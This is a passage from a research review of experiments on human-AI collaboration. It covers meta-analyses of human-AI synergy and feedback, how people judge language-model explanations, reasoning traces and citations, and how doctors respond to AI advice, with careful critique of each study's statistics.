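People usually performed better with the AI's help than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Neither explanations nor displaying the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either comparison, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to both features.

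That advice goes further than the evidence. An average effect near zero could mean that explanations rarely matter, or that some kinds help while others do harm. The results also varied widely. Sampling error accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in the comparison with the better party, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular system will do.

The difference between the third and fourth rows of the table is the most informative finding, and it matches the pattern in Campagner and colleagues' seven clinical datasets. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. One experiment they cite used the same interface for three tasks, with an AI that was 73 percent accurate on each. On bird photographs, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55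 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, which is below the AI's own 73 percent.

As with the clinical datasets, though, simple arithmetic may explain part of the difference, even if people were equally good at judging the AI in both situations. For example, people might follow their own judgment 70 percent of the time and the AI's 30 percent, and gain 4 points by choosing between them slightly better than at random. If they are 80 percent accurate and the AI 70, the mixture gives 77 percent, and the extra 4 points bring them to 81, just above their own score. If they are 70 percent accurate and the AI 80, the mixture gives 73 percent and they finish at 77, below the AI. This arithmetic alone can't explain the bird result, since 90 percent is 9 points above the better of the two. The hotel result needs no special explanation, because people who were barely better than chance had little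 to add.

This kind of analysis also leaves out tasks that neither people nor AI can do without the other, because every experiment in it had to measure people alone and AI alone. Akata and colleagues seem to have had those tasks most in mind when they defined hybrid intelligence.

Most of the AI in these experiments made predictions rather than generating text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. In this almost entirely new set of experiments, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

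The estimate of the loss is less certain than that of the gain. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, include a score for the AI alone. Without the eight most unusual experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20. The automated method could also have introduced errors. A second AI agent from a different company checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no mistakes in the averages or sample sizes, but the human checks were small and done by the researchers themselves. Because peer-reviewed papers take time to appear, most of the results must come from models weaker than those available by late 2026.

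This time, explanations were associated with a larger gain over people alone. That may not mean they helped people evaluate the AI's answers, because people who accept more answers from an AI that is more accurate than they are will score higher even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes. Experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues treat all such comparisons as exploratory and did not correct for making many of them.

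Synergy was also greater where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance, too few to support a conclusion. Dividing the work is attractive because people who have their own part no longer have to judge an explanation of every answer.

A prediction market is another way to avoid that judgment. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) had people and software agents trade contracts on whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the study. The market price combined their opinions, so nobody had to accept or reject the software's advice. These mixed markets matched or beat markets of software agents alone in four of six fields and did worse in marketing and education. With only five findings per field, the differences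 between fields could easily be chance.

### Whether participants could learn

People get better at using advice when they find out how often it was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that few of the experiments gave participants that chance. The typical participant attended one session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never learned the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included outcome feedback, which tells participants the right answer after each case. All the experiments took place in a laboratory or online.

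Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without feedback. Their *g* compares the performance of the human and AI together with that of the better of the two alone, so a positive value means synergy.

| Group of results | Number of results | Average *g* | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
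| With explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

When people saw the AI's explanations but never learned the right answers, the person and AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both explanations and the right answers, the average synergy was positive, but its interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no synergy. Without explanations, learning the right answers seemed to make little difference.

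Feedback could make an explanation useful even when people can't check it. A doctor who learns from many overlays when to distrust the AI should learn faster if she also finds out each time what was really wrong with the knee.

The reanalysis doesn't establish that feedback increases synergy, because it compares different experiments with each other. None of the 74 papers randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so experiments with feedback may have produced more synergy for some other reason. Berger and colleagues say that their results are correlational. They adjusted for the other features that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time, and the direction of the effect held in all 12 models. These adjustments can't achieve much, though, because the 24 results come from only four papers.

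One of the four is Bansal and colleagues' paper. Their experiment had 11 groups who saw explanations, so it may supply nearly half of the 24 results. The researchers matched the AI's accuracy to people's to make synergy more likely. Participants did achieve synergy with explanations, so the paper raises the average for "explanations and feedback". But its own randomised comparison found that participants who got feedback achieved just as much synergy with a confidence score alone as with a confidence score and explanations. That comparison is better evidence of the effect of explanations than the difference between the last two rows of the table.

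The criticism of the older experiments is stronger than the case for the remedy. A single session of 30 cases, in which participants aren't shown the correct answers, can show how people treat an unfamiliar AI, but not how they would treat one they had used for a year. Berger and colleagues also examined three datasets that recorded every decision in order. Participants gradually learned to side with a more accurate AI only when the cases contained useful clues about whom to trust.

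Feedback is also easier to provide in an experiment than in a clinic. The doctor may find out what was wrong with a knee only if a surgeon later operates on it, and surgeons are less likely to operate on knees she called intact. She would then learn about her false alarms much more often than about the tears she missed.

### Whether participants knew enough to decide well

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, identify a different weakness. Researchers often conclude that people relied on an AI badly, but they argue that an experiment can support this conclusion only if it gives participants enough information for an ideal reasoner to work out the best decision. Without that information, participants' choices do not show that they reasoned poorly.

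Their main example is an imaginary experiment about booking flights. An AI predicts whether each flight will be late, and participants learn that it is right 80 percent of the time. They see a confidence score for each prediction, but nobody tells them exactly what it measures or how many flights in the experiment are late. The group that sees explanations follows more of the AI's wrong predictions, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

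The missing number, the share of flights that are late, affects how much a traveller should trust the AI's warnings. Suppose the AI is right about 80 percent of late flights and 80 percent of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, 80 percent of its warnings are correct and a traveller should usually heed them. If only one flight in ten is late, just 31 percent of its warnings are correct, because false alarms about the many punctual flights outnumber the correct warnings. A participant who doesn't know how common late flights are has to guess, and the researchers would count a wrong guess as a flaw in her judgment.

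Hullman and colleagues examined 46 published experiments on AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, people's decisions could be judged against a right answer, and in all 39 the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in those decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to work out the right answer in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in all conditions. In 25 of the 39, the researchers judged answers by a different standard from the one they used to set participants' pay. Some, for example, paid everyone the same amount and then criticised participants for inaccuracy.

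Bansal and colleagues' experiment passes the test for information, although participants earned bonuses for passing certain thresholds while the analysis counted every correct answer equally. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments pass the test only in some conditions, and all their participants received a flat fee.

The experiments' main comparisons hold despite this objection. If people were randomly assigned to receive explanations or not, and those who received them scored lower, the explanations lowered the scores. The pooled finding that people working with AI scored lower than the better of the two alone also still describes what happened in those experiments. The objection applies to the further claim that people are bad at judging AI, since many participants lacked what they needed to judge it well.

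Fok and Weld define appropriate reliance by grading a person's strategy, but they leave open what she should have known when she decided whether to follow the AI. In Hullman and colleagues' approach, the experimenter settles this by telling her. They recommend stating how common each outcome is, explaining exactly what a confidence score means, and comparing people's results with the best score possible with the same information. In the flight example, that best score might be well below 100 percent.

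Withholding the AI's accuracy from participants makes their mistakes harder to interpret, and it doesn't recreate a doctor's position. Doctors often don't know how accurate their AI is on patients like the one they're treating, so withholding this information may bring an experiment closer to their situation. But doctors also have years of experience and their own reasons for caring about the result, which crowdworkers new to the task lack.

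### People behind the average

The average gain or loss can be small even when people behave very differently. Ming (2026) found this pattern in a pilot forecasting study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*. Participants estimated the probability of 10 events in economics, politics or business, taken from Polymarket, a website where people bet real money on future events. They worked in teams of three, but each entered an individual forecast. Some teams could converse with a language model, whereas the standard design shows people a fixed prediction.

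Ming scored the forecasts by their average squared error, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. Answering "50 percent" to every question scores 25. People without AI scored 14.7, and the language models alone averaged 5.5. After looking at how the 42 people with AI had used it, Ming sorted them into three groups.

| Forecasters | Number | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
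| "Automators", who adopted the AI's answer with little thought of their own | 24 | 10.4 |
| "Validators", who used the AI to confirm what they already believed | 9 | 31.7 |
| "Cyborgs", who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| Language models alone | 4 models | 5.5 |

The 42 people with AI had an average error of about 13.6, slightly better than people without it and much worse than the models. No group among them scored near 13.6, so the average alone would misleadingly suggest that AI helps forecasters a little. Most people gained something by deferring, nine did worse than if they had answered "50 percent" throughout, and nine had a lower error than the best model, which scored 4.6.

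The best forecasters also scored higher than other AI users on questionnaires about curiosity, intellectual humility and taking another person's perspective. Scores on reasoning tests predicted how well people forecast alone, but not how well they forecast with AI.

These results are preliminary. Two of the groups have only nine members, and Ming defined the groups afterwards, so the styles may not have caused the differences in accuracy. The best group's advantage over the models' average could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.06). Ming writes that this group "matched or exceeded" the betting market, but the market's error was 3.5, slightly lower than the group's 3.8. The questions were live on a public website, so anyone who looked up the current odds could have done about as well as the best group without reasoning with the AI. Oddly, people who adopted the models' answers had almost twice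 the models' error. Ming is preparing a larger study with the groups defined in advance, and hopes to assign people to styles where possible.

A more conventional experiment also found a minority who did better than the AI. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also read a neutral explanation and lower among those who read explanations written to be persuasive. Some of the 24 were probably lucky, since anyone who overrides an AI a few times at random will occasionally beat it. Researchers would have to retest the same people on new cases to see whether the same ones beat the AI again.

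## Experiments in which people judge language-model justifications

In most experiments on explaining AI predictions, the researchers chose whether to add an explanation. But language models give reasons with almost every answer, even when no one asks, and the reasons are just as fluent when the answer is wrong. Researchers now test which of these justifications, and which additions to them, help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

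### Explanations, links and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. These people paid attention to supporting details, contradictions in those details and links to sources, so the researchers studied all three in an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw answers from an invented AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answer came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

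| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

With no supporting information, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed. The useful comparison is therefore between the rows.

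Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, and later papers usually cite this finding. But acceptance rose by 11 points for right answers and by less than 5 for wrong ones, so people were right slightly more often with an explanation (47.7 percent) than without one (44.5 percent). Kim and colleagues don't report the difference between the two increases as significant, and it may be due to chance. Links helped more, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones, and people who had them were right 52.6 percent of the time.

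Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When a wrong answer came alone, 65 percent said they would probably ask one, but only 28 percent said so when it came with an explanation. People who ask nothing further lose a chance to discover the error, and acceptance rates don't measure that loss.

Links helped even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked one. When people opened a source for a wrong answer, they ended up with the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent when they didn't. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful. Even those who clicked accepted the wrong answer in most cases, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

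Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered yes to the question about Brazil but gave the country's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which is about half. People accepted 70 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83 percent of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not assign contradictions at random, and with only three examples, differences between the questions may account for the gap. A reader could have caught the Brazil error by dividing one population by the other. An explanation can therefore be checkable in Fok and Weld's sense and still not prevent people from accepting a wrong answer, because many readers don't check.

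### More words, more confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all old models now. The questions were multiple-choice exam questions or trivia that most participants could not answer themselves, so they had to judge by the model's explanation.

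The researchers scored the estimates by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The researchers also scored the models' internal confidence, which was the probability a model gave to the letter it chose on a multiple-choice question, or to "true" when asked whether its own trivia answer was true. Internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so the models' explanations left out most of the information in their calculations about which answers were likely to be wrong.

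A further experiment varied the length of the explanations. People were more confident in an answer after a long explanation than after a short one, and least confident after a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is A". But they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

The wording also varied, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and people's estimates followed it closely. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The method simulates a model whose wording matches its confidence, but nobody in the experiment used such a model from start to finish.

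Even in the subset, people did not answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know what to replace it with. Bansal and colleagues' participants had the same difficulty with law-school questions. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, when people overrode the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions.

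### A score that blind acceptance cannot win

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a balanced verifiability score to solve a problem with using ordinary accuracy to measure readers' judgments. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, a reader who accepts every answer without reading anything gets 90 percent accuracy, even though she has caught no errors.

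The score is the unweighted average of four shares, one for each group of a model's answers. The groups depend on whether the answer is right and whether the reader judges it correctly before seeing a justification. Each share is the proportion of answers in the group that the reader judges correctly with the justification.

| Model's answer | Reader's verdict on the answer alone | What a good justification does | Share judged correctly under blind acceptance |
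| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | "Right" | Exposes the error | 0 |
| Wrong | "Wrong" | Leaves her verdict unchanged | 0 |
| Right | "Wrong" | Changes her mind | 1 |
| Right | "Right" | Leaves her verdict unchanged | 1 |

A reader who accepts everything now scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, the same as someone tossing a coin. A reader whose verdicts never change also scores 0.5, because she gets the second and fourth cells right and the other two wrong.

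Equal weights make it possible to compare models that differ in accuracy, but the resulting score does not predict how many mistakes a user will make in practice, because that depends on how often the model is wrong. The score can also be very unreliable for a model that rarely errs, because a cell with three answers counts as much as a cell with 150.

In a small study, Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and English to judge a model's answers to 40 competition-level mathematics problems, ten for each cell. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight others with one, and could not use paper or a calculator. Their accuracy was 0.836 without justifications and 0.809 with them.

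The 19 students each made eight judgments of each kind, or 152 per kind, so the two figures correspond to about 127 and 123 correct judgments. A difference of four is far too small to support the paper's conclusion that justifications can hurt. It is more reasonable to conclude that students who could judge most of the answers on their own gained little from the justifications.

Most of the paper's scores come from AI raters, because collecting thousands of human judgments would have been too expensive. Three small commercial models read each answer and replied yes or no. The study with students checked whether these raters behaved like people. When both saw justifications, agreement between the raters and the students was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhu and colleagues call this high, though it would more usually be called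 moderate, and they measured it only on mathematics.

### Are better models harder to check?

Zhu and colleagues used these AI raters to compare seven models on five sets of 200 questions. They report that the more accurate models tended to be harder to check. The table gives their results for MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Of the wrong answers that the raters rejected when they saw the answer alone, the last column gives the share they still rejected after reading the justification.

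| Model | Accuracy | Balanced verifiability | Caught errors that stayed caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.563 | 0.654 | 0.844 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.624 | 0.629 | 0.657 |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 0.628 | 0.648 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3 | 0.712 | 0.639 | 0.568 |
| Grok-4 | 0.716 | 0.539 | 0.198 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 0.771 | 0.590 | 0.353 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.833 | 0.563 | 0.275 |

This is the best evidence for the claim, because even DeepSeek-V3 got about 33 of these questions wrong. When the raters read its justifications, they accepted nearly three quarters of the errors they had caught without them. On competition mathematics, DeepSeek-V3 made only three errors and Qwen3 four, so their low scores there are very weak evidence. Llama4-Maverick is a clear exception in that set, since it answered 90 percent of the problems correctly and had the highest balanced score of the seven models.

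Persuasive writing may not be the only reason the raters missed errors. They could reason in a scratchpad before judging an answer without a justification, but had to reply immediately when they were given one. This difference may explain some of the missed errors. Accurate models also fail mainly on hard questions, which the raters, as small models, may have been unable to answer themselves. The score corrects for difficulty only roughly, by separating answers that the raters judged correctly without a justification from the rest.

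The paper's detailed results also suggest that post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, improves verifiability, although the paper says verifiability stays flat. The researchers followed two models through post-training on four sets of questions, and the balanced score rose by between 0.05 and 0.13 in all eight cases, mostly because raters became much better at recognising right answers. But in all eight cases the raters also became somewhat more likely to accept a wrong answer they had caught on their own. An assistant's polished reasons seem to make its right answers easier to accept but weaken readers' correct objections to its wrong ones.

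Rewriting a justification in a clearer style did not reliably help. Numbered steps, formal wording and simpler language all lowered the score on grade-school mathematics. Zhu and colleagues had more success when they added information. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with other answers to the same question and pointed out where they conflicted, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim, and notes in the text marked those it found false. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09, but a reader of those notes mainly relies on a second AI's verdict.

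They also tried rewriting a model's least confident answers to sound uncertain. This typically raised the score by less than 0.02, and making every answer sound uncertain often worked best. Steyvers and colleagues had found that wording that reflects the model's confidence helps people, but the two results are compatible. Their participants gave probabilities, which a phrase like "I am not sure" can easily shift, whereas the AI raters could only say yes or no. Steyvers and colleagues had also chosen questions on which the model's confidence varied widely. A doctor might well use such a phrase to decide how closely to look at a scan, even if it rarely changes her verdict by itself.

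### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of justification on problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They recruited high-school graduates, who would know the basic concepts but could rarely solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a model that displays its reasoning trace. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it.

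The paper reports *R*, the share of right answers that people accepted, and *A*, the share of all judgments that were correct. Because half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers accepted, *W*, follows from these two:

*A* = (*R* + 1 − *W*)/2, so *W* = 1 + *R* − 2*A*.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted (*R*) | Wrong answers accepted (*W*) | Accuracy (*A*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
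| Answer alone | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

The abstract makes two strong claims about these results: reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

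The numbers don't support either claim well. People who read the reasoning trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw the answer alone, but only about 2 points more of the wrong ones. In a separate table, which gives slightly different figures, they accepted marginally fewer of the wrong ones (54.0 percent against 54.2). The trace was therefore informative, since it raised acceptance mostly for right answers. The trace and the two-sided explanation also led to the same accuracy, 60.4 percent, but people with the trace accepted more wrong answers, while people with the two-sided explanation rejected more right ones.

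The differences could also easily be due to chance. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, few enough for chance to produce a gap of up to about 14 points between two groups. The largest gap in that column, between one-sided and two-sided explanations, is 11 points. Palod and colleagues did not test whether the differences are significant. Two-sided explanations are worth studying further, but this experiment does not yet justify preferring them.

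Which format is better would also depend on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 95 times in 100 and people behave as they did in this experiment. Per 100 answers, readers with two-sided explanations would reject about half a wrong answer more than readers with traces, but also about eight more right answers. This could be worthwhile if a wrong answer can kill a patient, but a waste of time if it can only spoil a meal.

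Another weakness of two-sided explanations is that the objections may not apply to the answer. In one example from the paper, the AI had correctly solved an integral, and the model asked for objections wrote that the answer could be wrong if someone mishandled a substitution or forgot a factor of one half. Those mistakes are possible in any solution of this kind, and the AI had made neither. If a model produces objections to every answer, readers have to work out whether they apply, or the objections will only make them more suspicious in general.

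People's opinions of the justifications were a poor guide to their value. In 83 percent of cases, people said that a one-sided explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written the explanation afterwards. They said the same of reasoning traces in only 57 percent of cases, even though these came from the same model before it answered. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87 percent of the time and judged it correctly 56 percent of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 36 percent of the time and judged it correctly 67 percent of the time. Some traces may have been confusing because the model's reasoning was muddled, in which case a reader's frustration is a useful sign that the answer may be wrong.

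### Should models show their reasoning at all?

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that developers and users should stop asking models to give people reasons for their outputs. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment. They say a reasoning trace reads like a person thinking aloud, with phrases about weighing evidence and revising assumptions. Readers may therefore come to see the model as something that can think, even if the trace does not describe how the model reached its answer.

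Lack and colleagues accept that a visible reasoning trace doesn't necessarily increase deference. They argue that people defer to something they see as a thinker only when they also believe it knows more than they do, just as people wouldn't let just anyone calculate a drug dose. On this account, a reasoning trace makes deference possible, and the model's reputation for superior intelligence leads people to defer.

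This account of how overreliance could arise is plausible, but the recommendation goes beyond it. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw no reasons had the lowest accuracy of the five groups. A reader can check a line of algebra in a trace even if the trace is unfaithful. The evidence better supports warning people that a trace is not a record of how the model reached its answer.

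### Formats people like and formats that help

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested six formats for displaying a model's reasoning on 50 people recruited in university classes. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, factual question-answering and logic, and kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six formats. They then planted a single error in some of the solutions and asked participants whether there was an error and, if so, at which step.

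| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct solutions | Planted errors located |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| One of several sampled solutions, with how many agreed | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
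| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Plain step-by-step reasoning did best on both measures. With the most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, people located only 57 percent of the errors. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences do not match what helps them.

The mismatch is weaker than it sounds, because the plan beat plain reasoning by only 13 votes to 11. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, people chose plain reasoning most often, with 16 of 50 votes. Their opinion of the series of subproblems was less accurate. It got the most votes as the best format for locating errors and for critical evaluation, and people did locate nearly all the errors in it, but they also raised the most false alarms.

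The percentages also come from very few judgments. In the error task, each person judged each format once, so each row covers at most 50 judgments, split between correct and flawed solutions. The false-alarm rates of 7.7 and 20.8 percent could be 2 of 26 people and 5 of 24. For the factual questions, the researchers planted errors in only two formats, the subproblems and the template, so those two rows cover a different mix of tasks from the others. Each person also saw all six solutions to the same problem, so someone who had just read a correct version could find the error in the next one by comparing them, which a normal user can't do.

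The experiment suggests that designers shouldn't assume extra structure makes reasoning easier to check, because it gives readers more to read and more places to suspect a mistake. People disagreed about which step mattered most, and their agreement was lowest for the template.

### Source passages or a written explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct way to help people check an answer, by showing them the relevant part of the source. They gave 162 members of the public three news articles about conserving threatened animals. For each article, an AI had filled in five fields, including where the study took place and what it found. On average, 30 percent of the entries were wrong. One, for example, placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada.

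One third of the participants had the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the AI's entry, and the rest saw a written explanation from a language model. The last two groups could not open the article.

The paper reports overall accuracy and the share of all entries that people accepted. Because 30 percent of entries were wrong, these two figures determine how often people accepted correct and wrong entries. If *P* is the share accepted and *A* is accuracy, the share of wrong entries accepted is (*P* − *A* + 0.3)/0.6. The last two columns of the table are calculated this way and are approximate.

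| What people saw | Seconds per entry | Accuracy | Right entries accepted | Wrong entries accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 46 | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33 | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| Written explanation | 25 | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

The accuracy figures are close, and the differences between them are not statistically significant. But people with written explanations accepted about 60 percent of the wrong entries, two to three times as many as the other groups. They also accepted nearly all the right entries, which were more common, and this offset their errors, so ordinary accuracy did not reveal the problem. Zhu and colleagues describe the same effect.

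The passages saved time compared with the full article without letting more errors through, but people who saw them rejected about one correct entry in six. Irons and colleagues suspect that this happened when the passages did not contain enough to confirm an entry. The wrongly rejected entries were mostly lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article. For simple facts such as the location, all three groups were about equally accurate.

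The comparison was somewhat unfair to written explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each entry and explain why the entry was or wasn't correct, so participants had good reason to trust the explanations. In fact, the researchers had instructed the model to justify each entry, and it usually justified wrong entries as well as right ones. Explanations from a model that had looked for errors might have done much better. The result applies to the common case where a model justifies an answer it has been given.

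Passages helped much more here than links did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where people still accepted 68 percent of the wrong answers. One likely reason is that the passages were short and one click away, whereas a link leads to a whole web page that the reader has to search. The researchers also excluded articles for which participants had not opened the supporting material, so the results describe only people who looked at it. Designers still have to get people to read the passages.

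### Short sessions, planted errors and paid readers

Participants in these experiments typically spent 15 minutes on Kim and colleagues' questions and 17 minutes on the animal articles, and even the mathematics students finished in under an hour. Like the older experiments, these were too short to show whether people learn over months that a certain model writes its most elegant paragraphs when it is wrong. Lack and colleagues give the example of a washing machine that always underestimates how long it will take. Its owner soon stops believing the display because she sees when the cycle ends, but people who ask a chatbot about history or medicine often never find out whether it was right.

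Wrong answers were also unusually common, making up 30 to 50 percent of answers in most of the experiments. Researchers need many errors to measure how often people catch them, but participants who see one every few minutes have a strong reason to stay alert. Users of a current model may go a long time without seeing one, and people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often people accept wrong answers in everyday use. Clicking on sources may be another sign of this alertness. Participants opened a link in 26 percent of the cases where they had one, while Lack and colleagues cite a figure of less than 1 percent for people who see Google's AI summaries.

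How easily people notice an error can also depend on how it arose. Irons and colleagues asked a model for plausible but incorrect entries, and Lim and colleagues altered a single step in a correct solution. With planted errors, researchers know exactly where the mistake is and can show the same mistake in several formats. But an altered step may clash with the correct steps around it, which makes it easier to notice than a misunderstanding that runs through a whole solution. Palod and colleagues, like Steyvers and colleagues, used mistakes that the model had made by itself. In both studies, readers given ordinary justifications were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

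The choice of readers may matter most. Palod and colleagues recruited people who could not solve the problems, to isolate the effect of the justification. Such readers can judge whether a solution sounds right but often can't check it. The students in the study by Zhu and colleagues could judge most answers without help, so the justifications could add little. Doctors differ from both groups. A radiologist who reads that the fibres break off near the thighbone knows how to look for the break, and her patient will suffer if she doesn't. But she may have little time to look, because she has many other scans to read.

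## Experiments with doctors who receive AI advice and explanations

Doctors can compare an AI's advice with their training and the patients they have treated. Experiments so far suggest that this expertise helps them reject bad advice, though not reliably, and that they also reject a lot of good advice.

### Experience and wrong suggestions

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*).

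| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped radiologists a lot when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right. Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, not with no suggestion, so part of each gap is due to the help that right suggestions gave. The run of 10 right suggestions may also have taught the radiologists to trust the AI. Sánchez concludes that evidence of this kind, from single or limited studies, can't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

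Jabbour and colleagues, also in 2023, tested whether explanations protect doctors from bad advice. They gave 457 clinicians written cases with AI predictions, some of which were systematically biased, meaning that the AI kept making the same kind of mistake. Some clinicians also saw a visual explanation overlaid on the patient's image. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: the biased predictions made clinicians less accurate, and the explanations did not remove the effect. An explanation that highlighted an irrelevant part of an image could have exposed a bias, but only to a clinician who noticed that the highlighted part was irrelevant.

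Doctors also may not be able to tell from their own confidence when an AI is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, experienced and inexperienced clinicians assessed children for autism with an AI's support. They were right 62.5 percent of the time when the AI suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0 percent of the time when it didn't, but their confidence did not follow the AI's accuracy. Part of the gap in accuracy may arise because an AI is more likely to fail on children who are hard for anyone to diagnose.

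### Citations that look convincing

Source passages helped members of the public check an AI's entries about news articles. Doctors might use them even better. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, which searches medical guidelines and a dermatology textbook and then has a language model answer from the passages it finds.

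Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage contained enough information to support the answer, and kept or changed their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

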